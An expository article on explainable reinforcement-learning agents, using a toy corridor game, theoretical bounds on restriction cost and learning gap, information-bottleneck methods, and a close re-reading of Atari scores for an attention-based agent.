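# Reinforcement-learning agents built to be explainable: how they work and what explainability does to performance

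## What it means to build explanation into an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and Atari video games, control robots, and propose treatments for diabetes and sepsis. Most of the best-known agents compute their actions with deep neural networks, which contain thousands or millions of numerical weights, and inspecting all of those weights may not reveal why an agent took a particular action.

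To avoid that situation, some researchers build in a part that people can read. Before training starts, they give the agent a map of the image areas that matter, a named subgoal, a rule, a written reason or something similar, and they design the agent so that its decisions pass through this part. The worry is that the agent then plays worse, or learns more slowly, than it would have without the readable part. A small game is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to test this.

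### A corridor, a ticket and a gate

A simple game takes place in a corridor of five squares. The player starts on square 3, with a ticket on square 1 and a gate on square 5. Each move subtracts one point. Reaching the gate with the ticket adds ten points and ends the game, but the gate stays shut if the player doesn't have the ticket. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here a picture of the corridor, and chooses an *action*, left or right. The *reward* is the change in points. The ticket disappears from the picture once the player has it, so the picture shows everything the agent needs to choose its next move.

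A *policy* is the rule by which the agent gets from an observation to an action. One run of the game from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*. The best policy here walks two squares left and then four squares right, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Researchers often count later rewards for less. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write the discounted return from step *t* as

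$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the same six moves are worth about 1.22.

The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. The *action value*, written Q, gives the expected return after a particular action in that state. At the start of the corridor, with no discounting and if the agent acts optimally afterwards, Q is 4 for left and 2 for right, because a step to the right adds two moves, one out and one back.

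The agent has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, does so with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

where *s′* is the next state and α sets the size of the correction. Start every estimate at zero, with α = 0.5 and no discounting. The first time the player gets through the gate, the last move brings a reward of 9 and its estimate rises to 4.5; the second time it rises to 6.75. The estimate for the move before it starts to climb only in that second successful episode. So even a five-square game takes repetition, and an Atari game has far too many possible screens for a table of estimates. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and this is where the agent stops being readable.

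### Reading the agent, or explaining it afterwards

Suppose two agents both play the corridor perfectly. The first follows a rule that says to go left if the picture shows the ticket and right otherwise. The rule selects the action, so anyone who reads it knows what the agent will do. This explanation is *intrinsic* because it is read from a component that the agent uses to decide. The second agent uses a neural network. An analyst can blur one patch of the picture at a time and measure how much the network's choice shifts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes several methods that do this on Atari games. The resulting map of these shifts is *post hoc* because a separate procedure produces it after training and the agent never uses it.

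Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful, because one that reproduced the model's computation exactly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and even one that always agrees can reach the same predictions from different features. Rudin adds that a map of important pixels leaves out what the network does with them. For one photograph of a dog, the map supporting "Siberian husky" looks nearly the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". This objection also applies to maps that come from inside an agent.

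Distillation, which means training a simpler policy to imitate one that has already been trained, falls between intrinsic and post hoc explanation. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) wrote such imitations as plain Python. One of them controls the car in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The program uses one formula each to score pushing left, coasting and pushing right, then selects the action with the highest score. Each formula multiplies the car's position and velocity by fixed numbers and adds a constant. At position −0.5, with the car rolling right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. The formulas are an intrinsic explanation of the car's behavior as long as they control it, but a post hoc explanation of the network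 they imitate.

### What a design can expose

An attention module shows which locations in the input contribute to the decision. A two-part agent shows the subgoal one module passes to the other, such as "fetch the ticket". A layer of named concepts, a decision tree or a list of rules shows the conditions the action depends on. An agent that produces language can state reasons in words.

An attention map is a set of weights, one for each region of a picture. If the corridor picture is split into three regions, the network computes a *key* and a *value* for each. The key is a short list of numbers that describes what the region contains, and the value is the information it can contribute (unrelated to the value function). The agent also computes a *query*, which describes what is relevant at the moment. To score a region, it multiplies the query and the region's key entry by entry and adds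 up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

| Region | Key | Score for query (2, 0) | Weight | Score for query (0, 2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (ticket) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Middle (player) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Right (gate) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.79 |

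Suppose the values are −1, 0 and +1 for the left, middle and right regions. The module outputs their weighted sum, which is −0.58 for the first query and +0.68 for the second. Later layers can turn the −0.58 into a step left. The weights are the *attention map*. Since the later layers receive only the weighted sum, the module acts as a *bottleneck*, a narrow component through which information must pass before it can affect the action. The image is the same in both cases, and only the query differs. Attention is *top-down* if the query comes from the agent's internal state, such as a memory of earlier steps, and *bottom-up* if the weights depend only on the current image. In a working agent, the lists are longer and training sets all the numbers.

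Researchers disagree about whether such a map counts as intrinsic. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024, sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and how they explain it. The survey counts 54 works that learn a policy in a readable form: 20 hierarchical policies, 12 sets of rules, 10 decision trees, and 12 graphs, equations and programs. Another 34 approximate an opaque policy with a readable substitute. Saulières instead places the 15 works on attention among the explanations of single actions, beside the maps that analysts make by blurring. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also list attention-based agents with the post hoc methods.

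This is partly right, because a reader of an attention map still cannot follow the layers that come after it. But unlike blur-based maps, attention weights scale what reaches those layers, so they are intrinsic by the definition above, though only partly informative. Experiments are still needed to determine how well a map or a stated reason reflects what drove the action.

Saulières also notes that researchers introduced hierarchical policies to improve performance and generalisation on tasks that break down into parts, not as a means of explanation. The structure that makes these policies readable may therefore be useful even when nobody needs an explanation. Of the 20 hierarchical works in the survey, 12 focus on interpretability.

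### Measuring what the readable part costs

An explainable agent can perform worse than an ordinary one in several ways, and a study that measures one of them may not measure the others. *Sample efficiency* is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given return. One corridor agent might reach a return of 4 after 50 episodes and another after 500, even though they end up equally good. *Final return* is the return the agent settles at by the end of training.

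*Generalisation* concerns situations that differ from those seen in training. The rules "if the picture shows the ticket, go left" and "go towards the ticket if there is one, otherwise towards the gate" are both fully readable, and both were perfect in the original corridor. If the corridor is mirrored, so that the ticket is on the right and the gate is on the left, a player following the first rule walks to a shut gate and loses a point with every further move, while a player following the second still scores 4.

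Each of these measurements compares the explainable agent with an ordinary agent, called the *baseline*. A weak or badly tuned baseline can make the explainable agent look better than it is. An *ablation* is a more controlled comparison, in which the experimenter removes or changes one component and keeps the rest. But if the attention module adds a million weights to the network, a gain may come from the extra weights, so a careful experimenter replaces the module with something of similar size.

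A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance events in a training run, including the network's initial weights. The same agent can do well with one seed and badly with another, so a comparison based on one seed provides very little evidence about which agent is better. Even with several seeds, the result can depend on whether scores are compared by median or mean. If an explainable agent scores 4, 4 and −10 over three seeds and its baseline scores 3 each time, the explainable agent has the higher median but a much lower mean.

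Scores from different games also come in different units, so researchers who test on Atari usually report a *human-normalised score*:

$$100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

If random play in the corridor averages −14 and a person scores 4, an agent that scores −5 gets 50%. An agent that outscores the person gets more than 100%. When the person barely beats random play, small differences in raw score become large differences in percentage, so a few such games can dominate an average. Kohler and colleagues use the same formula with the expert network in place of the human. They summarise the results with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half, which limits the effect of extreme runs.

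### Must readability cost performance?

Many researchers expect that making an agent explainable must lower its performance. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of an agent that computes Q as a weighted sum of features. People can see what each feature contributes, but a weighted sum cannot represent every relation, so when the true relation is more complex, the agent estimates Q badly and acts badly. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) likewise write in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that in critical applications people often accept lower performance in exchange for a simpler, more interpretable algorithm.

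The corridor shows how this happens. Suppose the agent has three features: the player's position, whether the player holds the ticket, and whether the action is "right". In a weighted sum, "right" adds the same amount to Q with or without the ticket, so the agent prefers the same direction everywhere and never finishes the game. A fourth feature, equal to 1 only when the player holds the ticket and moves right, fixes this. With a negative weight on "right" and a larger positive weight on the new feature, the agent plays perfectly and is about as readable as before. The agent failed at first because of the choice of features. Yi and colleagues themselves report a linear method that matched or beat the methods they compared it with, in simulations and on data from the Chinese platforms Kuaishou and Taobao.

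Rudin goes further and calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for explainability. She argues, in part, that people assume this trade-off without evidence. As an example, she reproduces a chart from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows more accurate kinds of model as less explainable. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, which is another case of the baseline problem.

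Rudin also cites COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, which needs more than 130 inputs. A model of three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and larger improvements came when the team could interpret the results and correct the data. Rudin suspects that such cases are common because a finite dataset often admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If those models are numerous and varied enough, some are probably close to a simple function, in which case a simple, accurate model exists, though it may be hard to find. Rudin and colleagues repeat the claim that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but they grant that very small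 models almost always lose some accuracy.

All of Rudin's cases are prediction tasks, and most are supervised, meaning the model learns from a fixed set of examples with the right answers. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, may learn only many steps later whether it did well, and affects what it observes next with every action. Rudin and colleagues accept that interpretability is generally harder in reinforcement learning. They point to an earlier method that wrote policies as short programs and scored slightly below the networks it imitated. The imitation may have caused the lower scores, or there may have been no good short program to find. They list as an open problem how designers could test in advance whether one exists.

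Experiments by Kohler and colleagues suggest why evidence from prediction tasks may not carry over to agents. Small policies that learned only from states the expert had visited did worse than policies that also learned from states they had reached themselves, probably because a small copying error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the next error is larger. So two policies can be almost equally accurate on a fixed dataset but earn very different returns.

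Their results on the trade-off are mixed. They distilled roughly 40,000 small policies, which almost always matched the expert on classic control tasks such as MountainCar. On simulated robots and Atari games, the policies fell short on average, even with the best imitation method. Small neural networks tended to score highest on the control tasks and trees on the Atari games, so the more readable form sometimes performed better. The study measured readability by how quickly a policy could be computed and how briefly it could be written out, as stand-ins for human understanding. Because every policy copied a network that had already learned the task, the results don't show how fast a readable agent would learn on its own.

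## Theory: when a restriction costs performance and when it helps

How well an agent can play and how quickly it learns to play are separate matters, and a readable design can push them in opposite directions. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. Write π* for the best policy of any kind, π_R for the best policy that the readable design can express, and π̂ for the policy that training actually produces. The shortfall then splits into two terms:

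$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_R)}_{\text{restriction cost}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_R) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning gap}}$$

The restriction cost cannot be negative, because π* is the best of all policies and π_R is one of them. It is zero if the design can express an optimal policy, such as the rule "left if the picture shows the ticket, otherwise right" in the corridor. The learning gap depends on the training algorithm, the amount of experience and the random seed. A restriction leaves fewer policies to choose from, so the agent may find a good one sooner. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) makes nearly the same split and calls the two terms asymptotic bias and overfitting.

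The numbers in this table are invented. The readable agent's restriction cost is 6.

| | Unrestricted agent | Readable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 100 | 94 |
| Learning gap early in training | 20 | 6 |
| Return early in training | 80 | 88 |
| Learning gap late in training | 2 | 1 |
| Return late in training | 98 | 93 |

The readable agent scores higher as long as its learning gap is more than 6 points smaller than the other agent's. Early in training its gap is 14 points smaller, so it leads by 8. Late in training its gap is only 1 point smaller, so it trails by 5. A researcher with only enough compute for a short run will therefore report that readability improves performance, while one who can train for longer will report that it reduces performance, and both will be correct.

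A restricted agent that outperforms its baseline therefore does so because its learning gap is smaller, and the baseline might still overtake it with more training or better tuning. This holds only if the baseline can express every policy that the explainable agent can. An explainable agent with a memory that its baseline lacks can express policies the baseline can't, and its best possible return may well be higher.

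### Why fewer policies can mean less data

The player in the corridor can face eight situations that call for a move: squares 2 to 5 without the ticket and squares 1 to 4 with it. With two actions in each, there are 2⁸ = 256 deterministic policies. If the designer lets the player see only whether it holds the ticket, there are two situations and four policies, one of which is still optimal. The restriction doesn't lower the best achievable performance, and the player has much less to learn.

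François-Lavet and colleagues put a bound on the learning gap for an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. They assume that the dataset contains *n* sampled moves for every pair of situation and action, and that the algorithm estimates the environment from these samples and solves the estimate exactly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{learning gap} \le \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|\Phi|\,|A|^{1+|\Phi|}}{\delta}}$$

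where |Φ| is the number of situations the agent can tell apart, |A| the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 12.0 with eight situations and 6.5 with two. So the agent that sees only the ticket gets the same bound from 54% as many samples per pair. It also has four pairs to cover instead of sixteen, which brings the total down to about 13% of the data.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. In this five-square game with γ = 0.9, the bound for eight situations exceeds the largest possible return until every pair has about 2,400 samples. François-Lavet and colleagues call their bounds loose. They add that measures of complexity reveal little about how deep networks generalise, since networks with very many weights often generalise well.

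A separate line of theory does not assume that the permitted policies include a nearly optimal one. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds how much data an agent needs, using measures that depend only on the set of policies, much as classical supervised learning theory does with sets of prediction rules.

### Hidden input and memory

A small set of policies is no use if all of them are bad. Suppose the designer hides the ticket and shows the agent only its position. There are now five situations and 32 policies, still far fewer than 256, but none of them finishes the game. On square 2 the player has to step left before it has the ticket and right afterwards, and the two pictures look the same. (A player that moves at random gets through eventually, at a point a move.)

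The original game was *fully observed*. Hiding the ticket made it *partially observed*, because the picture no longer shows everything the agent needs. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) describes the general case as a state (x, y) of which the agent sees only x. In other designs, an attention module that adds up its weighted regions can lose their positions, and a program with a depth limit can be too shallow to include every condition it needs.

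Memory can sometimes recover the lost return. If the agent also remembers its previous position, it can start left, turn round on square 1 and otherwise keep going the same way, which earns the full return of 4. This works because the sequence of positions reveals whether the player has the ticket. If a coin toss before each game decides whether the ticket is on square 1 or square 2, an agent that sees the ticket earns 4 or 6, an average of 5. An agent that doesn't see it, even with a perfect memory, does best to walk to square 1 every time, and earns 4. Its earlier positions don't reveal the result of the toss, so the restriction still lowers the average return by 1.

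François-Lavet and colleagues have a bound for this cost too:

$$\text{restriction cost} \le \frac{2\,\varepsilon R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

Here ε bounds the difference between the agent's estimate of the hidden state, based on the information it has kept, and an estimate based on the whole history. The same analysis covers an attention mechanism in the first layers of a network. The mechanism should not discard observations that the estimate depends on.

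Remembering more also multiplies the situations the agent can tell apart, so the learning gap may grow. François-Lavet and colleagues tested this on 50 randomly generated problems with five hidden states each, using agents that learned from between 2 and 5,000 recorded episodes. With few episodes, the policies that used the current observation alone did best. The best memory length increased with the number of episodes, up to the maximum of three observations. Neural networks overfitted less than the simple estimation method, but they still did worse with a long history than a short one when data were scarce.

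A memory module can improve an agent's score for reasons other than remembering. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls tasks "memory improvable" only if the gains come from coping with missing information, and collects such tasks into a benchmark. Many earlier tests only masked some of the input or added noise, which leaves out cases such as one object blocking the view of another.

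### When a restriction makes learning harder

A restriction can also enlarge the learning gap, even when its restriction cost is zero. DeWeese and Qu use an environment with two states, left and right. Action L moves the agent to the left state or keeps it there, and action R does the same for the right. Changing state costs 2, staying on the left costs 1, and staying on the right is free. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so its policy is one number, the probability of choosing R. It starts on the left 60% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Always choosing R costs 1.2 on average, and an agent that could see the state would do no better. Always choosing L costs 5.4 on average.

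Suppose the agent starts out choosing L almost every time. Policy gradient methods, which make many small changes to a policy in the direction that improves it most, evaluate R by the total penalty from choosing it once and then returning to the old policy. From the left state, that means a penalty for crossing, another for coming back and then 1 per step, for a discounted total of 6.8. Staying put gives a total of 5, so training pushes the probability of R back to zero. Crossing lowers the total only if the agent chooses R at least four times in a row, and such sequences are so rare under the old policy that they have almost no effect on the gradient.

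An agent that sees the state escapes this trap. It first learns to stay on the right when it happens to start there, since a single R in that state lowers the cost from 6 to 4.8. Once it always stays there, crossing from the left has a total cost of only 2, so it learns to cross too. The restricted agent can't change its behavior on the right without also changing it on the left, because it has to act the same way in both states. A readable design that groups two different situations under one concept could create the same trap.

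DeWeese and Qu address this by drawing a deterministic policy at random and following it for *k* steps before drawing again. They prove that training then comes close to the best deterministic policy the restriction allows, and that the remaining gap shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

### Charging for information

Instead of hiding part of the input, a designer can leave all of it in place and charge the agent for using it. The agent passes its observation through an internal summary Z, and training maximises

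$$J(\pi) - \beta\, I(S;Z)$$

The *mutual information* I(S;Z) measures how much the summary Z reveals about the state S. The information-bottleneck objective for an agent subtracts β times this quantity from the expected discounted return. If the eight situations in the corridor are equally common, a summary that identifies the situation carries three bits and one that records only the ticket carries one bit. Both allow perfect play, for a discounted return of 1.22. At β = 0.1 the first scores 0.92 and the second 1.12, so the objective favours recording only the ticket. At β = 10, recording the ticket scores −8.8. An agent with an empty summary that tosses a coin for every move scores higher, at about −7.8 on average, so the restriction lowers performance again when β is too high.

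The mutual information is too hard to compute for images, as *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so researchers penalise an approximation. They add random noise to the summary and measure how far its distribution for the current state is from a fixed reference distribution. This distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is on average at least as large as the mutual information, so keeping it small limits how much information the summary carries about the state.

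Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, applied this penalty to the state. They argue that an agent has seen only a few kinds of state early in training, so it can easily mistake a coincidence for a useful feature, and that the penalty should favour features that hold more widely. They first tested this on artificial classification data with two cues, one of which was useless in the test set. Networks with the bottleneck relied more on the cue that still worked than networks with other common safeguards against overfitting did, particularly when training data were scarce.

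The first test on agents used Multiroom, a grid world where the agent must cross one, two or three rooms, with a new random layout in every episode. Over 30 seeds, the bottleneck agent solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. Training and testing drew on the same layouts, so the result concerns the learning gap more than transfer to a new kind of environment. The second test used CoinRun, a platform game, with 500 levels for training and new levels of the highest difficulty for testing. The bottleneck agent beat a baseline that already had two safeguards against overfitting, but this comparison used only three seeds. Most of the other safeguards tested made the baseline worse.

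The noise in the summary can also lead the agent to take a bad action that ends the episode early, and it makes the training updates less stable. Igl and colleagues therefore switched the noise off while the agent was acting and kept it in part of the update. The 43% and 21% figures come from this version. On single rooms, switching off the noise slightly lowered performance.

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, charged for something else. Their agent receives a goal G, such as the location of a target, and they maximise

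$$J(\pi) - \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

The penalty applies only to the information that the action A carries about the goal once the state is known, so the agent can use the state without penalty. This encourages habits that suit many goals, with exceptions only where the goal makes a difference. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the bar, the goal makes a difference at the junction. Goyal and colleagues call such places *decision states* and map them by plotting the penalty at each location. Their approximate penalty, like that of Igl and colleagues, is an upper bound on the information. One line of their derivation reverses the inequality, but the objective they use is correct.

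Agents were trained to find an object in a set of small rooms and then tested in larger ones. An ordinary agent succeeded in 56% of trials in medium rooms and 36% in large rooms, while the InfoBot agent succeeded in 81% and 61%. With β set to zero, which keeps the architecture but removes the penalty, success fell to 44% and 24%. The architecture alone therefore did worse than the ordinary agent, and the penalty accounts for the gain. In another maze task, agents trained on a 6 × 6 grid were tested on an 11 × 11 grid. InfoBot reached the goal 64% of the time, against 47% for the best alternative and 5% for a plain actor-critic agent, averaged over three seeds.

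These experiments are good evidence that using less information can help an agent outside its training conditions, but weaker evidence about readability, because in both methods training decides what the agent drops and leaves a summary of unnamed numbers. A designer who builds in named concepts chooses what to keep before training, and may keep what people can name instead of what the task requires. A bottleneck can even be meaningless by construction, as in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026), which passes the network's features through a few fixed random directions. Comparing a readable bottleneck with a random one of the same width would help separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the narrowness.

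### A readable agent with a guarantee

Yi and colleagues prove a bound for their linear method, which learns feature weights from a fixed record of decisions made in T stages. The method fits the weights for the last stage first, then works back to the first stage, using each stage's estimates as targets for the stage before it.

Features that hardly vary in the data cause trouble. Ordinary least squares divides by the variance in each direction of the feature space, so for variances of 1 and 0.01 it multiplies by 1 and 100, and any noise in the second direction grows a hundredfold. Ridge regression adds a constant λ to each variance first. With λ = 0.1 the factors become 0.91 and 9.1. A *spectral cut-off* ignores every direction whose variance is below λ, so the factors are 1 and 0. A larger λ distorts the weights more but makes them less sensitive to noise. Yi and colleagues choose λ from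 the data at each stage, and prove that with high probability

$$\text{expected shortfall} \le C(T,\mu)\; N^{-\frac{r+1/2}{2r+s+1}} \times (\text{logarithmic factors})$$

Here *N* is the number of recorded trajectories, adjusted for the dependence between them. The constant *r* is large when the true weights depend little on low-variance directions, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is small when a few directions account for most of the variation. In the worst case, *r* = 0 and *s* = 1, the shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of *N*, so halving it takes sixteen times the data. For large *r*, the rate approaches the square root of *N*, and halving the shortfall takes about four times the data.

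The proof assumes that the best possible Q is exactly linear in the chosen features at every stage. Under this assumption, the restriction causes no loss in performance, so the theorem bounds only the learning gap. The proof also assumes bounded rewards and feature values, records that become nearly independent as they get further apart, and data in which every action has a probability of at least 1/μ at every stage.

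The last assumption weakens the theorem because C(T, μ) contains the factor μ^(T/2). In the Kuaishou experiment, the agent chose among 200 videos at each of six stages. With 200 actions, μ is at least 200, so the factor is at least 200³, or eight million. Yi and colleagues had 619 training trajectories. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but it can hardly explain why the method did well on a dataset of that size.

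The claim that the method matches or beats its competitors also needs some qualification. It beat the other linear methods, but a deep network had the smallest error in the simulation by a narrow margin, even though the simulated data came from a linear model. That error measures the difference between predicted and true outcomes, not return. On Kuaishou, the network and a kernel method, which is also opaque, both earned more reward than the linear agents, and on Taobao they earned slightly more. The linear agents trained much faster. On Kuaishou, the kernel method took about 28 times as long to train as the spectral cut-off.

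One of the Taobao results fits the two-term split. The agent earned a reward of 0.02 with all 14 features, 0.045 with the three most important, and 0.025 with two. Removing features cannot raise the best return that a weighted sum can reach, so unless the difference is noise, the three-feature agent did better because it had fewer weights to estimate. Three was also the best of the sizes tested, so 0.045 probably overstates the agent's performance somewhat.

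None of this gives a guarantee for an agent that plays from images. A deep network learns its features while it learns to act, so there is no fixed set of features in which Q could be assumed linear, and no reason to set the restriction cost to zero. The agent also collects its own data, and as it improves it may almost stop trying some actions, which violates the condition on μ. Even if these conditions held, the bound would be too loose to be useful for long games, because with only two actions and 100 decisions, μ^(T/2) is already about 10¹⁵.

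## A 57-game comparison: agents with top-down attention

Theory gives no useful guarantee for agents that play from images, so researchers have to test how a readable part affects performance. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) tested attention maps on 57 Atari games. They built an agent with a top-down attention bottleneck, trained a separate copy on each game, and compared the scores with those of two agents without one. They claim only that the attention agent is competitive with ordinary agents, and they spend most of the paper on what its maps show.

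### From the screen to the action

At each step *t* the agent receives a colour image X of 210 × 160 pixels. A *vision network* turns the image into a grid of 27 × 20 cells and describes each cell with 128 numbers. Its first layers are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small filters everywhere in the image. Its last layer, a ConvLSTM, keeps a memory s_vis at every cell, so the description O can include motion:

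$$O(t),\; s_{vis}(t) = \mathrm{vis}\bigl(X(t),\, s_{vis}(t-1)\bigr)$$

The agent splits the 128 numbers for each cell into a key of 8 numbers and a value of 120. To both it appends the same 64 numbers, the *spatial basis*, which encode the position of the cell and never change. A typical entry for row *i* and column *j* of a grid with *h* rows and *w* columns is

$$S_{i,j} = \cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w)$$

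and the 64 entries differ in their frequencies *u* and *v* and in whether they use cosines or sines. A full key K now has 72 numbers and a full value V has 184.

The queries come from a separate memory, an LSTM (long short-term memory), which is a common kind of network for carrying information from one step to the next. A small network takes the state of the LSTM after the previous step and produces four queries of 72 numbers each:

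$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q\bigl(s_{LSTM}(t-1)\bigr)$$

The current image has no influence on the queries, and this makes the attention top-down. For each query *n*, the agent scores every cell and applies the softmax function across the grid, which gives four attention maps:

$$A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l}\bigr)}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp\bigl(\sum_l q^n_l K_{i',j',l}\bigr)}$$

It then adds up the values, weighted by the map, into an *answer*:

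$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j}\, V_{i,j,c}$$

The LSTM receives the four answers and the four queries, together with the previous action and reward. It updates its state and produces an output *o*, from which further layers compute the probability of each action and an estimate of the value function:

$$o(t),\; s_{LSTM}(t) = \mathrm{LSTM}\bigl(a^1, \dots, a^4,\, q^1, \dots, q^4,\, s_{LSTM}(t-1)\bigr)$$

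The 540 cells hold 64,800 numbers about content. The four answers contain 480 sums of these numbers, plus 256 numbers about position. All the information the agent gets from the current image is in these 736 numbers. The same reward signal trains the vision network, the queries and the LSTM together, without any separate instruction about where to look.

### How a sum loses position

In a row of four cells, one contains a ball. That cell has a key and a value of 1, and the empty cells have 0 for both. For a query of 3, the ball's cell scores 3 and the others score 0, so the softmax weights are 0.87 for the ball's cell and 0.04 for each empty cell. The answer is 0.87. If the ball moves to another cell, its weight and value move with it, so the answer is still 0.87. An agent that receives only this number can detect the ball but can't locate it to catch it.

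The spatial basis fixes this. With a single row and the frequency *v* = 1, the formula gives the four cells the numbers 1, 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The agent appends them to the values, so the answer has a second entry:

| Ball in cell | Content entry | Position entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.54 |

The keys also contain the position numbers, so a query can select a place instead of an object. A query of 0 for content and 3 for position gives the four cells weights of 0.68, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.00. The content entry is then 0.68 if the ball is in cell 1 and close to zero if it is in cell 3 or 4.

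When a query matches several objects, averaging their positions can make them look like a single object somewhere else. With balls in cells 2 and 4, the position entry is 0.02, almost the same as for a single ball in cell 3. *Feature-Attending Recurrent Modules for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Carvalho, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) points out this weakness. Adding more frequencies helps to distinguish the two cases. For *v* = 2, the four cells have the numbers 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the new entry is 0 for the two balls but −0.83 for the single one. With 64 position numbers and four queries, the Atari agent can tell many such arrangements apart, but it has to learn to decode the numbers.

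### Scores on the 57 games

Both baselines use a deep *residual network*, a convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers. The feedforward baseline computes its action directly from the output of this network and has no memory. The recurrent baseline puts an LSTM on top. Mott and colleagues give these human-normalised scores for agents trained on a single game:

| Agent | Median | Mean |
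|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| Recurrent baseline | 45.0% | 1222.0% |
| Attention agent | 407.1% | 1649.0% |

The attention agent leads on both measures, by a wide margin on the median. The scores in the table of individual games look much more even. By a count from that table, the attention agent is ahead of the feedforward baseline in 26 games, behind it in 26 and level in 5. It is ahead of the recurrent baseline in 37 games, behind it in 16 and level in 4.

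The median can favour attention in spite of the 26–26 split because it is the middle of one agent's own list of scores and takes no account of which game each score comes from. Over all 57 games, the attention agent's middle score is 401.1%, in Wizard of Wor, where the feedforward agent scored 842.5%. The feedforward agent's middle score is 275.0%, in Enduro, where the two agents scored the same. So the attention agent has the higher median although it won neither of the games that set the two medians. (The published averages are slightly different because they fit 56 games, as if Mott and colleagues had left out one in which every agent scored about zero.)

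The median changes when games move from one side of the middle to the other. The attention agent scored above 300% in 30 games and the feedforward agent in 27. When attention replaced the feedforward network, five games rose above 300% (Amidar, Asteroids, Berzerk, Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest) and two fell below it (Chopper Command and Tennis). Few scores lie between 275% and 400%, so a net shift of three games was enough to raise the median by more than 100 points. A heavy loss in a game that was already in the lower half doesn't change the median. In Battle Zone, the attention agent scored 2.1% and the feedforward agent 151.9%, but the attention agent's median would be the same if it had scored 150%.

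The mean has the opposite fault, since it depends mostly on games with scores in the thousands. The attention agent leads by 169.5 points on average, but without Assault, Asterix and Time Pilot the lead would be about 3 points. Without Chopper Command, the game where it trails by the most, the lead would be about 279 points.

Mott and colleagues also trained single agents on all the games at once. The attention agent scored higher than the feedforward agent in 22 games, lower in 34 and the same in 1. The order of the medians also reversed, with 26.4% for the attention agent and 31.7% for the feedforward agent. One LSTM may have trouble learning what to look for in 57 different games, but the paper doesn't test this. Overall, the bottleneck seems to have reduced performance only a little when each agent learned one game, and somewhat more when one agent had to learn them all.

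### Where attention failed

The even count hides enormous differences between games:

| Game | Feedforward | Recurrent | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 8.5% | 0.6% | 546.5% |
| Chopper Command | 5885.2% | 8622.1% | 12.3% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 216.2% | 2.1% |

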